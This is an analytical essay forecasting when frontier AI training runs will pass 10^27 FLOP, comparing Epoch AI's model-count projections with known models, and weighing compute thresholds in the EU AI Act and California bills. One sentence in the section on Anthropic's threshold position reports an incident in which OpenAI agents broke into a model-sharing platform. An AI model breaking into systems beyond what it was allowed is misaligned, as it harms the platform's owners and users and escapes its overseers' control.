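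A forecast that starts from an outlier can fail even if its growth rate is reasonable. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, compute would have grown 64-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but GPT-3 used at most 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's 2018 trend had this problem and was also too steep. It is safer to start from the fitted line or from the average log compute of the five or ten largest recent models.

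The typical model and the largest model need separate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that the average notable model in 2030 will use 10^26 FLOP, the frontier amount in 2025. At the current growth rate of 4.3 times a year, the average would reach 10^27 FLOP about 1.6 years later. The largest model is already close to 10^27 FLOP, so the average could reach that level about five years after the largest model does.

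### When a model will pass 10^27 FLOP

The highest current estimate is GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, from September 2026. The time until the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP is:

years = log10(10^27 / current estimate) / log10(growth per year)

The table uses growth rates of 5 times a year, the trend for frontier language models, and 1.7 times a year, the pace from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. The second row shows the results if the estimate is three times too high.

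| GPT-6 Astra's true compute | At 5 times a year | At 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 weeks (autumn 2026) | 6 weeks (autumn 2026) |
| 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 months (mid-2027) | 26 months (late 2028) |

The error in the starting estimate matters more here than the growth rate. If GPT-6 Astra used just 7% more compute than estimated, it has already passed 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centres doubles every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. That rate gives dates between those in the two columns.

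The first row is too precise to take literally, because the record rises in steps. The last three records each came 14, 5 and 14 months after the previous one. If the next takes between 5 and 14 months, it will arrive between February and November 2027. It would need only about 6% more compute than GPT-6 Astra to pass 10^27 FLOP, and the two growth rates would put the largest model at 1.7 × 10^27 or 6.1 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2027. The best forecast for passing 10^27 FLOP is therefore 2027, but there is a real chance it will happen later if the current estimate is much too high.

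Anthropic's next large model is one candidate, since Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment. If pretraining takes three to five months, as it probably did for GPT-4.5, it will end between April and June, and post-training will follow. Forecasts that extrapolate from past growth can't account for deliberate delays like this one, and longer delays would make their dates too early.

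### Epoch AI's projection of model counts

A regulator also needs to know how many models will pass a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's May 2025 projection covers notable models with a compute estimate. It counts a base model and the versions post-trained from it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. The method has four steps:

1. Multiply the cost of the largest training cluster by the speed that each dollar buys and by the length of the run, to get the compute of each year's largest run.
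2. Take the residuals of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and shift them so that the highest one lines up with that run.
3. Adjust the upper end of this distribution to contain the expected number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
4. Draw the year's expected number of notable models from the distribution and count those above each threshold.

Three of the inputs differ between scenarios. The table gives their values for 2030 and the resulting number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

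| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The other three inputs are the same in every scenario, though each has an uncertainty range. Epoch AI assumed that computing speed per dollar would grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, that the largest training run would initially last 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year, and that the historical spread of models would continue.

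In the median scenario, past trends continue and the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. About 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 in this scenario, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

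Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these runs. At first, the median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, and the aggressive scenario had a $2 trillion cluster. Both needed too much power, so Epoch AI scaled them down. The final median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then.

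In a test on past data, predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four compute thresholds when they used data up to 2022. When they used data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These errors are large for thresholds near the frontier, which only a handful of new models may cross in a year.

The result also depends on how far ordinary models lie below the largest one. Using the spread from 2017 instead of 2010 can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, though Epoch AI doesn't say whether it caused the difference. An outlier at the top would change the counts, because lining it up with the largest run pushes all the other models further down. Epoch AI uses all 15 years, which makes the projection less sensitive to any one outlier.

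### How the projection compares with December 2026

Published estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra clearly above 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded that too, and Claude Opus 4 may have. This total of three to five models is far below the median projection of 30 by the start of 2027, and below the 10 in the conservative scenario. It is also well below the 24 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2026.

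Undisclosed models could account for part of this difference. Epoch AI projected the number of models with compute estimates, so growing secrecy lowers the later count even if developers trained as many large models as expected.

Overestimates have the opposite effect. Before Anthropic's disclosure, a count that included every leading Claude model would have looked closer to the projection than it should have.

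Slower growth at the top probably explains much of the remaining gap between the projected and known counts. If the largest run had grown 4.6 times a year from Grok 3's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by September 2026, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The largest known run is therefore about 11 months behind the median scenario. Delaying the projected counts by 11 months gives roughly 10 models at the end of 2026 instead of 30, which would fit the known models plus a few undisclosed ones. A fair comparison would separately report clear cases, borderline cases and leading models without compute estimates.

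### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act counts training compute more broadly than Epoch AI's database does. The Act's recitals include compute for generating synthetic data as well as for pretraining and fine-tuning, so a model's legal total can be higher than its published estimate. EU guidelines also treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

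California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised the bill's revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

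New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

Several proposals from 2026 would use 10^25 FLOP instead. In October, a bill drafted by Anthropic with that threshold was circulating in the US Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In December, a California senator introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that very large developers can spend on frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Mowshowitz also endorses it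 in *RTFB* (2026), along with AB 1, a companion bill that would strengthen SB 53.

### How a fixed threshold comes to catch ordinary models

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because training compute is rising across the whole distribution. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at the compute of the largest current model, which used 800 times as much as the typical notable model. If typical compute grows 4.3 times a year and residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, coverage grows as follows.

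| Years since the threshold was set | Typical model's compute relative to the threshold | Share of new notable models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 times below | 1% |
| 1 | 190 times below | 4% |
| 2 | 43 times below | 10% |
| 3 | 10 times below | 22% |
| 4 | 2.3 times below | 39% |
| 5 | 1.8 times above | 58% |

In this example, the typical model passes the threshold after about four and a half years, close to the five years in Epoch AI's projection for 10^26 FLOP. The real distribution may not be a bell curve, but a different shape would mainly change how quickly coverage rises in the first few years.

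The number of models above the EU's compute threshold is already growing. GPT-4 exceeded it in March 2023, Epoch AI had listed 33 such models by June 2025, and Kumar and Manning expect at least 103 by the end of 2028.

The cost of reaching a fixed threshold also falls. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. If computing speed per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the same run would cost less than $4 million after five years, which many more companies could afford.

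### Thresholds tied to the largest model

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need much more capacity unless they replace a fixed threshold with one that changes over time. One option is to cover every model with at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of new models in that range stays roughly constant from year to year.

The rule's weakness is that a single outlier can move the threshold. Grok-3 had an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's June 2025 list, so a threshold at a tenth of its compute would have covered 6 of the 25 models with estimates. Without Grok-3, the largest model would have been Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same rule would have covered about three-quarters of the others. By training one very large model, a company would have exempted most of its competitors from the rules, even though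 their models were no less capable than before.

Based on GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Many of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would probably fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The regulator would also need an accurate training compute figure for the largest model, which developers have reason to keep secret.

A regulator could reduce the problem by using the fifth-largest model as the reference, because one new outlier could move the reference by only one place in the ranking. A published trend line for the largest models would be even steadier, but the regulator would have to revise it when growth slowed.

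A threshold set relative to the largest models would also rise over time, by about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues estimate that a threshold meant to cover models of the same ability would have to fall about sixfold a year. If both thresholds started at the same level, they would differ by a factor of about 30 after one year. Regulators therefore have to decide whether their rules should cover the leading models of the day or every model that reaches a dangerous level of ability.

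### The dispute over compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter available because a regulator can use it before a model exists. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without revealing trade secrets. Capability tests and user numbers are more closely related to risk but come later. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to trigger notification and testing, then basing the model's safeguards on the test results.

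Heim and Koessler also respond to a 2024 paper in which Hooker questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, but think Hooker overlooks a threshold's limited purpose. A harmless model above the threshold would undergo some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below it is a more serious problem because it might not be tested at all.

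Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the higher threshold could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers and considers that reasonable.

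This argument supports keeping a compute threshold but lowering it. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, which would make them less dependent on the threshold.

Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. But if one developer is far more efficient than the rest, a threshold suited to the average developer could already miss one of the more efficient developer's leading models.

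Their advice to count only pretraining is also outdated. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and no more than about 14% in any large model they knew of. But reinforcement learning may have taken almost half of Grok 4's compute, so the EU's broader count now looks more sensible.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded companies an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the threshold with leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times higher. That figure is accurate for GPT-6 Astra, but most of the year's Claude models used at most ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies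 as costs fell. Adding a test based on money, like those in SB 53 and SB 27, would exempt them, but it would also exempt a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

Pretraining loss is another possible measure. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would wait to cross each shared limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

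backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is also bad news for international agreements to verify compute use, because they would rely on inspectors being able to monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and thinks training a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Finishing a run of that size in nine months takes roughly 11,000 H100s. If 10^25 FLOP became sufficient, about 1,100 would be enough, and a cluster of that size would be much easier to hide.
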